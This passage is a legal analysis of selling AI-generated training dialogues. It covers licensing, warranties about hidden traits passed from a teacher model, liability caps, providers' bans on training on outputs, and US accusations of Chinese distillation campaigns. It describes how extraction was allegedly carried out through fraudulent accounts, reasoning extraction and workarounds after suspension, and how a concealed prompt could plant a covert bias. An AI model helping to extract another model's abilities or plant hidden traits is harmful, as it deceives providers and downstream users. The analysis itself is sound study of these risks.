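V can restrict B more tightly than the owner of a protected database could, because of a 2015 ruling by the EU's highest court. *Ryanair v PR Aviation* concerned a price-comparison site that had taken flight data from Ryanair's website, whose terms forbade this. EU law gives lawful users of a protected database some freedoms that its owner cannot remove by contract. The court held that those freedoms do not apply to an unprotected database, so its owner may impose any restriction that national contract law allows. However, the Law Gazette notes that such terms can be enforced only against the other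 party to the contract. Wolters Kluwer's commentary, *Ryanair Ltd v. PR Aviation BV*, describes the same limit when someone spreads the extracted data online.

Public licences have this weakness too. Many uploaders attach Creative Commons licences to datasets, but the conditions of these licences don't apply to uses that would be lawful without permission. In 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use. If the answers have no copyright, a company may be able to train on them commercially without breaching the licence. The Linux Foundation's permissive data licence, CDLA-Permissive-2.0, avoids the issue by placing no restrictions on the results of analysing the data, including trained models. Both licences provide the data without warranties. A downloader faces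 few enforceable restrictions but gets none of the promises that are B's main reason to pay V.

### What B may do with the dialogues

*AI Training Data Licensing*, an undated guide by the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov on the site Terms.Law, recommends that the grant list training, fine-tuning and evaluation as permitted uses, and state whether it covers one model or also its successors. B's access to the dataset can end after a fixed period, but B's right to use the trained model should be permanent. Otherwise B would be left with a model trained on data it no longer has rights to.

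If the dialogues have no copyright, this grant is only V's promise not to object to their use. A field-of-use limit, such as customer service only, is likewise a promise by B. If B breaks it, V can claim for breach of contract but not for infringement, and may have trouble proving its loss.

In the guide's cautious approach to sublicensing, B's customers use the model under B's own terms while B stays responsible to V. That works if B sells access through an API, but not if B releases open weights, because C receives a copy of the model, changes it and could use it to write more training data. For an open release, B needs an express right to publish the weights and to let strangers adapt them.

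The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, has been drafting default rules for contracts that leave such points open. Under its *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (2026), B could use the data for any lawful purpose and for an unlimited time, and V could go on using and selling it. B could not pass the data on, but could give others "derived data" that is sufficiently distinct from the original. Factors in deciding whether it is distinct enough include whether someone could reconstruct the original from it, whether it can substitute for the original, and how much its maker invested.

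The draft's definition of data is broad enough to cover model weights. B could probably publish its weights under this rule, since they required a large investment and nobody would use them in place of V's dialogues. B would be in a weaker position if it used its model to write 50,000 new customer-service dialogues and sold them, because they would cost little to make and would compete directly with V's.

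Another draft article covers "passive" provision, where the recipient supplies the means of access and the person providing the data does not control its quality. A programmer who knowingly lets a reseller record conversations in return for cheap access might fit this description, and would then have no obligation to the reseller regarding the data's quality. The article was still under negotiation when UNCITRAL's *The “passive” provision of data* (2026) went to delegates for their October session.

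### Promises about where the dialogues came from

Tokmakov's other guide on Terms.Law, *Synthetic-Data Generation Contracts and the Indemnity Language That Actually Allocates Risk*, offers sample wording for a warranty of lawful source. The seller warrants that it had lawful authority for the data used to train the generating model and that it keeps supporting records. This wording suits a seller that trained its own generator, but V did not train A's model and has no way of knowing what went into it.

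V can give a firm warranty about its own conduct. It can promise that it wrote its prompts or had the right to use them, that it put no real customer's messages into them, and that it used an account A had authorised. For A's training data, V can pass on whatever promise A made, or give a warranty limited to its own knowledge. The limited warranty gives B little protection, because V knows almost nothing about that data.

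A separate warranty should cover A's terms of service. V should attach the version in force when it generated the dialogues and promise that those terms allowed it to sell the output for training. The UNCITRAL draft would make V responsible for third-party rights and claims that impede B's use of the data if V knew or could not have been unaware of them. V accepted A's terms, so it could hardly have been unaware of them, but it is less clear whether a ban that binds only V would count as such a claim. B should therefore not rely on the draft's default rule.

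The vendor should warrant the identity of the teacher model without limiting the warranty to what it knows. A vendor that buys access through a reseller can name the wrong teacher in good faith. If it warrants only that the name is correct to its knowledge, the buyer bears the loss from the vendor's choice of supplier. An unqualified warranty makes the vendor liable even when the reseller deceived it, which gives the vendor a reason to buy access directly from the teacher's developer.

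The warranty should also give the exact model version, because a developer can replace the model behind a product name. The *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, provides template clauses for companies that buy AI services, with sections on disclosing the base model and keeping the model version fixed. The toolkit does not deal with datasets, but B could adapt those sections.

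### Whether V can promise that there is no hidden trait

V cannot honestly state that the dialogues carry no hidden trait, because every teacher has lasting tendencies and B is paying partly for some of them, such as politeness. Whether a narrower statement about unwanted traits is true would still depend on B's base model and training settings, which V does not control. Tests on a trained model can also miss traits.

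A warranty can, however, be a promise to pay if a statement turns out to be untrue, and a seller may take on a risk that it cannot measure. V could honestly tell B, "We don't know whether there is a hidden trait, but we will cover your loss if you find one." This would be a form of insurance, and its value would depend on whether B could prove that the trait came from the dialogues and whether V had the money to pay. A small vendor that offers such cover without a limit may go bankrupt when a buyer makes a claim.

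V could keep a promise along these lines:

> We generated every dialogue with the model and version named in the schedule, through our own account with its developer, on the dates shown. No other model wrote, translated or rewrote any of them. The schedule contains every system prompt, prompt template and filter we used. We trained copies of the base models listed in the schedule on these dialogues, and further copies on dialogues that the dialogue-generating model produced without our system prompt. We ran the listed tests on all these copies and have disclosed every result. We do not promise that your model will be free of traits that these tests did not find.

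Each sentence concerns something V did or can check. The comparison copies can reveal a trait that V's own prompt introduced, but not one that A's model has by default, because A's model would pass that trait on in both sets of dialogues. To detect a default trait, V would need answers from a second teacher model. V should also run the tests on B's base model, if B is willing to name it.

### Who pays to retrain the model

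Suppose V breaks this promise. V used a system prompt to make the teacher favour one courier company and left the prompt out of the schedule, and B's model now steers customers to that courier. B spends $2 million on retraining. The contract caps V's liability at $200,000, the price of the dialogues.

B recovers at most $200,000 and bears the other $1.8 million, or 90% of the cost. It has no contract with A, and A did nothing wrong here. B could recover even less if its own contract also excludes consequential losses, as is standard in American contracts. A court could well treat the retraining as a consequential loss. B could then recover only its direct loss, which is the difference between what the dialogues should have been worth and what they were worth, and will usually be no more than the price.

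An indemnity may not help. The one that Terms.Law proposes covers third-party claims about intellectual property, privacy or confidentiality. Retraining is B's own cost, and favouring a courier violates none of those rights, so B needs separate wording that lets it recover that cost. Sellers also often exclude from the indemnity claims that arise when the buyer combines the data with other data, which almost every developer does in training.

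Under the guide's compromise, the seller pays for a claim to the extent that it comes from the source data or from memorised text, but not to the extent that it comes from the buyer's choices, such as the training procedure. This is workable for a copied passage, which someone can trace, but much harder to apply to a subliminal trait. Such a trait may need both the teacher's text and a particular training setting to appear, so neither party could show what share of it they had caused.

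Terms.Law says the fee is usually the wrong basis for a cap because it does not reflect the cost of retraining. It recommends a higher cap for the indemnity, often a multiple of the annual contract value, and no cap for certain breaches. With a cap of five times the price, V would pay $1 million and B would still bear $1 million. Covering the whole cost would take a cap of ten times the price.

V has good reason to resist. If it sells the same file to ten developers, it earns $2 million, but a fault in the file could force all ten to retrain at a total cost of $20 million. V would owe $2 million with the original cap, which is all its revenue from the file, and the full $20 million without a cap. If both sides put the chance of such a fault at 2%, removing the cap for B would add an expected cost of $36,000, or 18% of the price. B might gladly pay that, but nobody has the claims history to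 support the 2% estimate, and V could not spread the risk across its sales because the same fault would affect every buyer at once.

A sensible division of risk would keep the low liability cap for traits that V's stated tests did not find, but remove it where V misnamed the teacher model or hid a prompt, since V fully controls those facts. B can also reduce its own exposure by training on the dialogues last and saving a copy of the model beforehand. If an unwanted trait appears, B can return to the saved copy and repeat only the final stage.

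### Records, later discoveries and deletion

B cannot check V's promises without V's records. Terms.Law recommends a summary of the data's origin and processing at the time of sale, with a fuller confidential record if a third party later brings a claim. For generated data, B should have the right to see A's invoices and the log of requests before any claim exists, because they show which service V used. V should have to keep the records for as long as B's model is in use. B may also need them in court, since under the Chinese guidance that Zhao describes, a developer that denies copyright infringement may have to produce evidence of its training-data sources.

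V may learn of a fault years after the sale, perhaps from another customer. The UNCITRAL draft contains a provisional duty to report serious data breaches, but a hidden trait is not a breach of security. The contract should therefore require V to warn every buyer when it learns that the schedule was wrong or that someone has found a trait in a model trained on the file. It should also require B to report such findings to V, so that V can pass them on.

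Removing what a model has learned from a file is harder than deleting the file. Under the UNCITRAL draft, a recipient that has to return data could instead erase it from the systems it controls. If B deletes the dialogues, the courier preference stays in its model's weights. V's contract should state whether a duty to delete extends to the trained model, and B should accept that extension only for serious cases, such as data that V had no right to sell. Once B has published the weights, it cannot make C delete its copy unless C agreed to a term requiring deletion.

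### When the contract is silent

Many contracts will leave out some of these terms. E+H's *UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts* places data contracts somewhere between licence, sale, access and service, and the category determines which promises the law adds.

In the United States, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law of nearly every state, applies to goods, which it defines as movable things. Courts have often treated software on a disc as goods, but they disagree about downloaded software, and a text file is even less like a movable thing. A 2003 revision would have excluded "information" from the definition, but its sponsors withdrew it in 2011. If V wrote the dialogues to order, a court might instead treat the deal mainly as a service, and B would then usually have to show that V worked carelessly.

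If Article 2 applies, V impliedly warrants that the dialogues are fit for their ordinary purpose. If V knows B's particular purpose and B relies on V's expertise, V also warrants that they are fit for that purpose. V can disclaim both warranties by selling the file "as is". If V doesn't disclaim them, B still has to show that a file with a hidden trait falls below what the trade accepts, and the trade has hardly any settled standards. ICLRC's *Default rules for data provision contracts (fourth revision)* (2025), based on information from companies in Eurasian data markets, found that contracting practice was immature and terms varied widely. According to SESEC, China's National Data Administration has issued a model contract for data provision, which may in time make expectations there more uniform.

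German law gives B more protection. Its rules on the sale of physical things also apply to "other objects", which lawyers generally take to include data. The dialogues must match what the parties agreed, suit the use assumed in the contract and have the quality a buyer can normally expect. If they don't, B can demand a corrected file and, if V fails to supply one, reduce the price or withdraw from the contract. B can also claim damages unless V shows it was not at fault.

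German law could change the result of the $2 million example too. If the cap is in V's standard terms, a court may strike it out when it is lower than the loss that is foreseeable and typical for such a contract. V would then be liable for the full $2 million under the ordinary rules. A cap the two companies negotiated individually would normally stand, unless V had deliberately hidden the prompt.

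B also has limited time to sue. Article 2 generally gives a buyer four years from delivery, whether or not it has noticed the defect, and the usual German period is two years. If a trait first appears under a system prompt that C writes three years after the sale, a German claim would be too late unless V had fraudulently concealed the cause or the contract set a longer period.

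## Terms of service that forbid training on a model's outputs

Unless A's terms of service allowed the sale, V cannot truthfully promise B that it had the right to sell the dialogues. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft all forbid customers to use outputs from their models to train at least some kinds of model. Such a ban gives A a fairly simple claim against V, but it may be worth very little. A claim against B could be worth far more, but B never agreed to the ban, so A would need another legal ground.

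### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic ban training models that would compete with theirs. The ban appears in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals, the May 2025 version of its business agreement, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, from ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms, dates the Anthropic document to June 2025.

Three other developers go further and ban training whether or not the new model competes. Google (2026) does so in its general terms, and xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), does so in the enterprise version of its *Terms of Service* (2026). Microsoft does so in a consumer clause from 2023, which VentureBeat's *Microsoft changes services agreement to add restrictions for AI offerings* reproduces. For developers who use Gemini models through the API, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*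 (2024) ban training only for competing models, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists the same ban in the March 2026 version.

| Terms | Date | What customers may not train | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 1 January 2026 | "models that compete with OpenAI" | None stated |
| OpenAI, businesses | May 2025 | Models that compete with its products and services | Private classifiers; fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service |
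| Anthropic, businesses | 17 June 2025 | "competing AI models" | Anthropic's express approval |
| Google, general | 30 July 2026 | "machine learning models or related AI technology" | Terms for a specific service prevail in a conflict |
| ConductAtlas on the Gemini API | 23 March 2026 | Competing models | None listed |
| SpaceXSI, businesses | 27 October 2026 | AI systems of any kind | Permission in the customer's order form |
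| VentureBeat on Microsoft, consumers | 2023 | "any other AI service", directly or indirectly | None in the clause |

Google's general terms forbid using outputs to train any model, while its API terms forbid only training competing models. If B wanted the dialogues only to train a small model that sorts complaints, it is unclear whether Google's terms would allow it. The API terms prevail in a conflict, but the two bans may not conflict, since V can obey both at once. V could argue that Google had no reason to single out competing models if it had already banned training any model.

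All five developers also forbid reverse engineering in some form. OpenAI defines it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", which could be read broadly to cover distillation. But that reading would also forbid the private classifiers that OpenAI expressly allows, so a narrower reading is more likely.

OpenAI's second exception lets a business use outputs to fine-tune models that OpenAI itself provides, so an OpenAI teacher model can train an OpenAI student model. The two may share a base model, and Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass most readily between models that do. The exception protects OpenAI's commercial position but does not address that risk.

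A cloud company can also bind its customers to another developer's ban. Microsoft's *Model Specific Terms* forbid customers who use Black Forest Labs' image models through Microsoft from using the images to build competing products, for example by training, distilling or fine-tuning other models. If V buys access through a cloud company, it therefore has to read both that company's terms and the developer's.

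By contrast, the terms that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published with its R1 model in January 2025 let customers train other models on its outputs, including through distillation. V could sell dialogues from DeepSeek's model and tell every buyer where they came from. But DeepSeek's permission covers only its own rights. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek distilled Claude without permission, and DeepSeek cannot waive any claim Anthropic may have.

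### Whether V broke its contract

V opened an account with A and clicked to accept the terms, which is normally enough to form a contract. American courts generally enforce online terms when the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the customer clearly showed agreement. The federal appeals court for the western states applied that test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022).

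The developers also try to bind people who have not clicked to accept their terms. OpenAI treats use of its consumer services as agreement, and Anthropic's terms take effect at first access if the customer has not accepted them earlier. Use or access alone would be a weak basis for a claim against a programmer who uses Claude through a transfer station and never sees Anthropic's website. A claim against the station's operator would be stronger, because the operator opened the accounts and Anthropic forbids unapproved resale, regardless of what happens to the logs later.

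V did not train a model itself, but that is no defence under Anthropic's terms, which also forbid customers to support a third party's attempt to do what they ban. SpaceXSI likewise forbids customers to let third parties train on the output. OpenAI's business agreement is less clear. It forbids V to use output to develop competing models or to let its "end users" do so, but it defines an end user as someone who reaches the service through V's account or software, and B only bought a file. OpenAI would have to argue that selling training data to a model developer is itself a use of output to develop a model. OpenAI's terms for individuals also ban the automatic extraction of output, so V would breach them by using a script to collect 50,000 dialogues through a ChatGPT account, whether or not anyone trained on them.

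If the ban covers only competing models, A must also show that B's model competes with its own. A sells a general assistant and B's model answers questions about late parcels, but companies also build customer-service tools on general assistants, so B's model could win some of that business. Anthropic's terms do not define competition. American courts will often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it, but under Anthropic's terms neither side counts as the drafter. A customer could still rely on the help page where Anthropic tells customers they may train models that don't compete with its own.

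A then has to prove what V did. Its logs may show that V requested 50,000 customer-service dialogues, but many companies have honest uses for such text. If A gets a copy of V's file, A can match it against the logs. Otherwise, A has to infer from the behaviour of B's model which model's outputs it was trained on, which is weaker evidence. SpaceXSI requires customers to supply relevant logs and records when it suspects a breach. But it offers a zero-retention service that deletes each exchange within an hour and keeps no log, even for legal purposes, so it would lack its own best evidence against a vendor that used this service.

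### What A could get from V

Suppose V paid A $8,000 for access over the past year and sold the dialogues for $200,000. Contract damages normally compensate for the claimant's loss, so A cannot simply demand V's revenue. A would have to show that it lost business because B's model exists.

Under its own terms, Anthropic could recover little even if it proved a loss. The terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with no exception for breaches of the ban on competing models. If A had used the same terms, it could recover at most $8,000, or 4% of what V earned from the sale. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American businesses, makes the cap hard to avoid. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury,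 but can limit them for a pure breach of contract. To avoid the cap, Anthropic would need to show that the customer also violated a separate legal duty, for example by lying to obtain the account.

OpenAI drafted the liability terms of its business agreement more carefully. The exclusion of lost profits does not apply when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, and the 12-month liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A vendor that knew of the ban and sold the data anyway might therefore owe the full loss. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* also reports a 12-month cap in the January 2026 version. The consumer terms limit only OpenAI's own liability, so someone who distils through a personal account has no cap to rely on.

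V has a larger exposure, unrelated to A's lost sales. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's use of the service in breach of the ban, and pay any resulting judgment. This indemnity is not capped. If a user of C's product sued A over harm from a trait that began in A's model, V could owe the whole judgment under such a clause. For a small vendor, this could matter much more than the $8,000.

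A can act much faster by closing V's account. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the ban, without first proving the breach to an arbitrator or a court. But suspension only stops further access through that account. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes allegations that xAI kept training on Claude's outputs after losing access in January 2026, possibly obtaining them through personal accounts and the coding service Blackbox AI. If the allegations are true, even a large, well-known company could get around a suspension.

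A could also seek an injunction. Anthropic's terms leave both parties free to do so, while OpenAI's business agreement allows court action to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". An injunction could stop V from generating more dialogues, but it is less certain that one could apply to a file V has already sold. A federal injunction can bind outsiders who knowingly act together with the defendant, so B would take a risk by ordering more data after learning of one. B would not automatically have to withdraw a model it had already trained.

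*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the legal scholars Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford, found that model developers had suspended accounts but had not sought damages or injunctions to enforce such terms. Public court records may not show whether that has changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic send most contract disputes to arbitration, which is usually private.

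### Whether A can reach B

A's contract with V does not bind B, but B is an AI developer and may well have its own account with A. Whether B can train on V's dialogues then depends on how A's terms word the ban. OpenAI's business agreement covers output from the customer's own requests and expressly excludes responses generated for other users, so it would not stop B from training on the dialogues. Google's general terms forbid training on AI-generated content "from our services" and do not require that the customer generated it, so B could breach them by training on a file it bought from someone else. B might breach Anthropic's ban on supporting a third party if it paid V to use Claude for a forbidden purpose.

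If B has no account, A's best claim is probably that B induced V to break its contract. In California, A would have to prove a valid contract, B's knowledge of it, intentional acts designed to bring about a breach, an actual breach and a resulting loss. The claim fits commissioned data well because B told V which teacher to use, A's terms are public, and V would not have generated the dialogues without B's order. If B asked V to attach A's terms to the warranty, B can hardly deny knowing about the ban.

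If the dataset was ready-made, V generated it before B appeared, so B cannot have caused that breach. A might still argue that the sale was a second breach and that B induced it by offering to buy. This argument is stronger if A's terms forbid customers to let others train on the output than if they restrict only V's own use of the service.

B also cannot normally invoke the liability cap in the agreement between A and V. A could therefore claim its full lost profits from B, even if it could recover only $8,000 from V. An indemnity from V might not help B, because courts are reluctant to enforce indemnities for deliberate wrongdoing.

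Trade secret law offers A another claim, but A first has to identify a secret. The answers themselves are hard to call secret, because A sells them to anyone with an account, and Anthropic's terms even classify outputs as the customer's confidential information. A would have a better argument that the secret is the model as a whole and that V extracted part of it through mass querying. *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) gives this argument some support. In that case, a federal appeals court held that using software to copy a huge number of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But those quotes reproduced part of a database, whereas V's 50,000 dialogues reveal none of A's weights, so A would have to show that they disclose something else secret about the model. American trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, and whether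 a contract can take that freedom away is disputed. As with a leaked file, B would be liable only if it had reason to suspect V.

Laws against hacking fit even less well. Futurism's *Stealing from Thieves* quotes Google's threat analysts as observing that someone trying to clone a model's abilities can now use legitimate API access instead of breaking in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a person with permission to access information on a computer does not violate the main federal computer-crime law by using that access for an improper purpose. V had a valid account, so breaking the terms of service is probably not enough to violate that law. This changes once A revokes access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a violation where a company kept entering Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and had blocked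 it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that opens new accounts under false names, but B would be liable only if it took part in the access.

Copyright binds even people who have signed nothing, but it probably does not protect the dialogues. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that training on such outputs therefore does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour, and copyright does not protect systems or methods of operation. Even if a court found some copyright in the text, the likely owner would be V, who sold B the file, rather than A, because OpenAI and Anthropic both assign whatever rights they have in outputs to the customer.

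Karim compares the student model with a student who attends a professor's public lectures and then builds a course from the notes. The comparison fits B better than V, because V had promised not to use its notes that way.

A's last resort is unjust enrichment, the claim that B has kept a benefit at A's expense and ought to pay for it. But V paid A's price for every token, and B paid V $200,000. California courts also disagree about whether unjust enrichment is an independent claim. If A's complaint is essentially that B copied text, federal copyright law may displace the claim.

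### Objections to the ban itself

The same rule may threaten A's contract claim against V. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of telephone listings, even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that copyright gives rights against everyone, while a contract binds only the people who make it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court held that copyright law overrode a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics. A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), where the social network X tried to stop a company from scraping and selling its users' posts.

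A's claim is safer if the clause regulates access to the service instead of the use of text. Anthropic bans accessing its services to build a competitor, which resembles a condition on the use of a machine. OpenAI bans using output to develop a competitor, which looks more like control over copying. A court might still disregard this difference in wording, because the harm to either company comes from training on the output.

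A ban may also be easier to enforce in Europe than in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic apply Irish law to their European business customers, so the American rule on preempted claims should not decide the case. The *Ryanair* ruling lets a company restrict by contract the use of a database that neither copyright nor the EU database right protects. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply the same ban on competing models to individuals.

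The restraint on competition may also be void. California's section 16600 voids contracts that restrain anyone from carrying on a lawful business, but in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) the state's Supreme Court held that restraints between businesses are void only if they are unreasonable, which depends on their actual effect on competition. A could say that V and B remain free to compete using human-written text, a permissive teacher or their own models. That argument is good while such alternatives exist, but it would be weaker if every strong model came with the same ban. Anthropic's clause is also broader than it needs to be to prevent distillation. Read literally, it forbids using Claude to write ordinary software for any product that competes with one of Anthropic's, even if nobody trains a model on Claude's outputs.

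Henderson and Lemley combine these objections. They argue that copyright largely does not cover outputs or model weights, so it is unclear whether the developer has anything to license. They add that the law on when copyright displaces contract claims has become less favourable to developers, and that bans on competition are even harder to defend than bans on harmful use. They think private terms should not create something close to copyright where the legislature has provided none. They would prefer statutes that distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones, though they accept that developers would have fewer tools against misuse until such statutes are passed.

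The lack of a property right weakens A's case against B much more than its case against V. V made its promise in return for something valuable, access to A's computers. A gym can forbid members to give paid lessons on its premises without owning any right in exercise, but it cannot sue a stranger who learned the exercises from a member. A has much the same problem with B if B did nothing to bring about the breach.

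### The charge of a double standard

Many critics find it hypocritical that AI developers object when others train on their models' outputs, because the developers trained those models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses the US government of hypocrisy.

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting OpenAI in the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. It was the government's first direct intervention in lawsuits over generative AI's training data. The department argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence, and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". It also warned that requiring licences for everything would give foreign rivals an advantage.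 Days later, American security agencies condemned distillation by Chinese companies. Klaassen objects that Washington treats training as fair use when American companies do it but as an attack when Chinese companies do it to them.

Both positions can be legally correct. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but it does not excuse a broken contract or a fraudulent account. A developer can also distinguish training that produces something new from training that produces a substitute for the source. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had used a legal publisher's material to train a competing research tool. That decision went to appeal. Publishers also complain that chatbots that answer questions about the news substitute for their work.

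Developers have a harder time limiting the contract argument to their own outputs. Many websites' terms forbid scraping or AI training. A developer accused of breaking those terms can answer that it collected public pages without agreeing to them. B can give the same answer about A's terms. If A wants courts to enforce its ban against B, it has to explain why a publisher's ban should not bind A.

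The charge of hypocrisy is strongest against companies that have done what they forbid. Landes reports in *Musk Admits xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Models While Suing Them* that Elon Musk conceded in federal court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok. An earlier consumer version of xAI's *Terms of Service* forbade users to distil its service or build competitors with its output. Hypocrisy is not usually a defence to breach of contract, so Musk's admission would not free xAI's customers from their own promises, but it does make it harder for xAI to present distillation as obviously wrong.

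Developers answer that the dispute is about more than fairness. On its help page, Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safety measures, and that Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses such a model or prevent its misuse. It also objects to paying for infrastructure that competitors use against it. The safety concern is reasonable because a student model can learn a teacher model's programming skills from examples that contain no refusals, and the monitoring on the teacher's service does not carry over to the student. In the national-security version of the argument, hostile states could also gain those skills.

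But the safety argument does not explain why the ban covers only competing models. Anthropic allows customers to train models that don't compete with its own, and those models can also lack its safety measures and escape its monitoring. A small model for designing dangerous chemicals would be far more worrying than a competing poetry assistant, yet the competition clause is aimed at the assistant. Anthropic has a separate usage policy for harmful conduct, and the safety argument better supports that policy. The competition clause mainly protects Anthropic's investment, which is a legitimate commercial aim but a weaker reason than safety for courts to enforce the ban against third parties.

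The ban also creates a safety problem, because a vendor that has broken A's terms has a strong reason to hide which model generated its data, and buyers need that fact most when judging the risk of hidden traits. Honest vendors can avoid breaking the terms by choosing a teacher whose developer permits training. If A also sold a training licence that required vendors to name the teacher and disclose the prompts, V could sell the dialogues openly and B would know how they were produced.

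## Government measures against unauthorised distillation

American developers have weak contract claims against strangers who train on their models' outputs, and would find it even harder to enforce a judgment against a company in China, so they have turned to their government. During 2026 the White House, Congress and the security agencies proposed or took measures against distillation by Chinese companies. Most target covert extraction on a huge scale, but some could reach a vendor like V, and one could spoil the data that B buys.

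### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a rubric, which gave it scores for training its own model. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and using software tools.

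Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic published a summary instead of the underlying records, but if its account is accurate, it is good evidence of who sent the requests and weaker evidence of how much the answers improved anyone's model. OpenAI made a similar charge, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

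The government then made its own accusations. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported in July that a senior official had accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and alleges that the six took billions of tokens from American models, starting no later than late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills the companies targeted, but include no records that an outsider could check.

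At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to an American official cited in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. The government documents among them encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, without telling companies to distil American models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its models.

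### Dates that do not fit

The advisory's entry on DeepSeek cannot be right as written. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the American models came out.

| Models on the DeepSeek list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
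| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match any OpenAI model names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

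At least eight of the 12 models therefore did not exist when R1 came out. DeepSeek later released updates under the same names, including a new R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 in August, and it could have trained those on output from some of the listed models. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025, when the period in the advisory ends. The agencies may have combined records from a longer period under the wrong heading. In that case DeepSeek may well have distilled all 12 models, but the list would be little evidence of how it built the original R1 and V3.

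The error also weakens the passage that *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) calls the advisory's sharpest. In that passage, the agencies say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time to contribute to V3.

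Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a permissive licence in August 2025, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account or a transfer station to use it.

### How much distillation contributes

The advisory describes distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

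CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) takes a position close to the government's. It argues that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not run such elaborate distillation campaigns if they weren't worthwhile. It adds that Chinese engineers have said their industry relies on distillation, and that China has relatively few firms selling expert-written training data, so developers must get such material elsewhere. These are reasonable grounds to think distillation helps, but they do not show how much.

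CNAS also cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contain 150–400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 had about 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that even divided among the three companies, the total from the exchanges would exceed R1's dataset by orders of magnitude.

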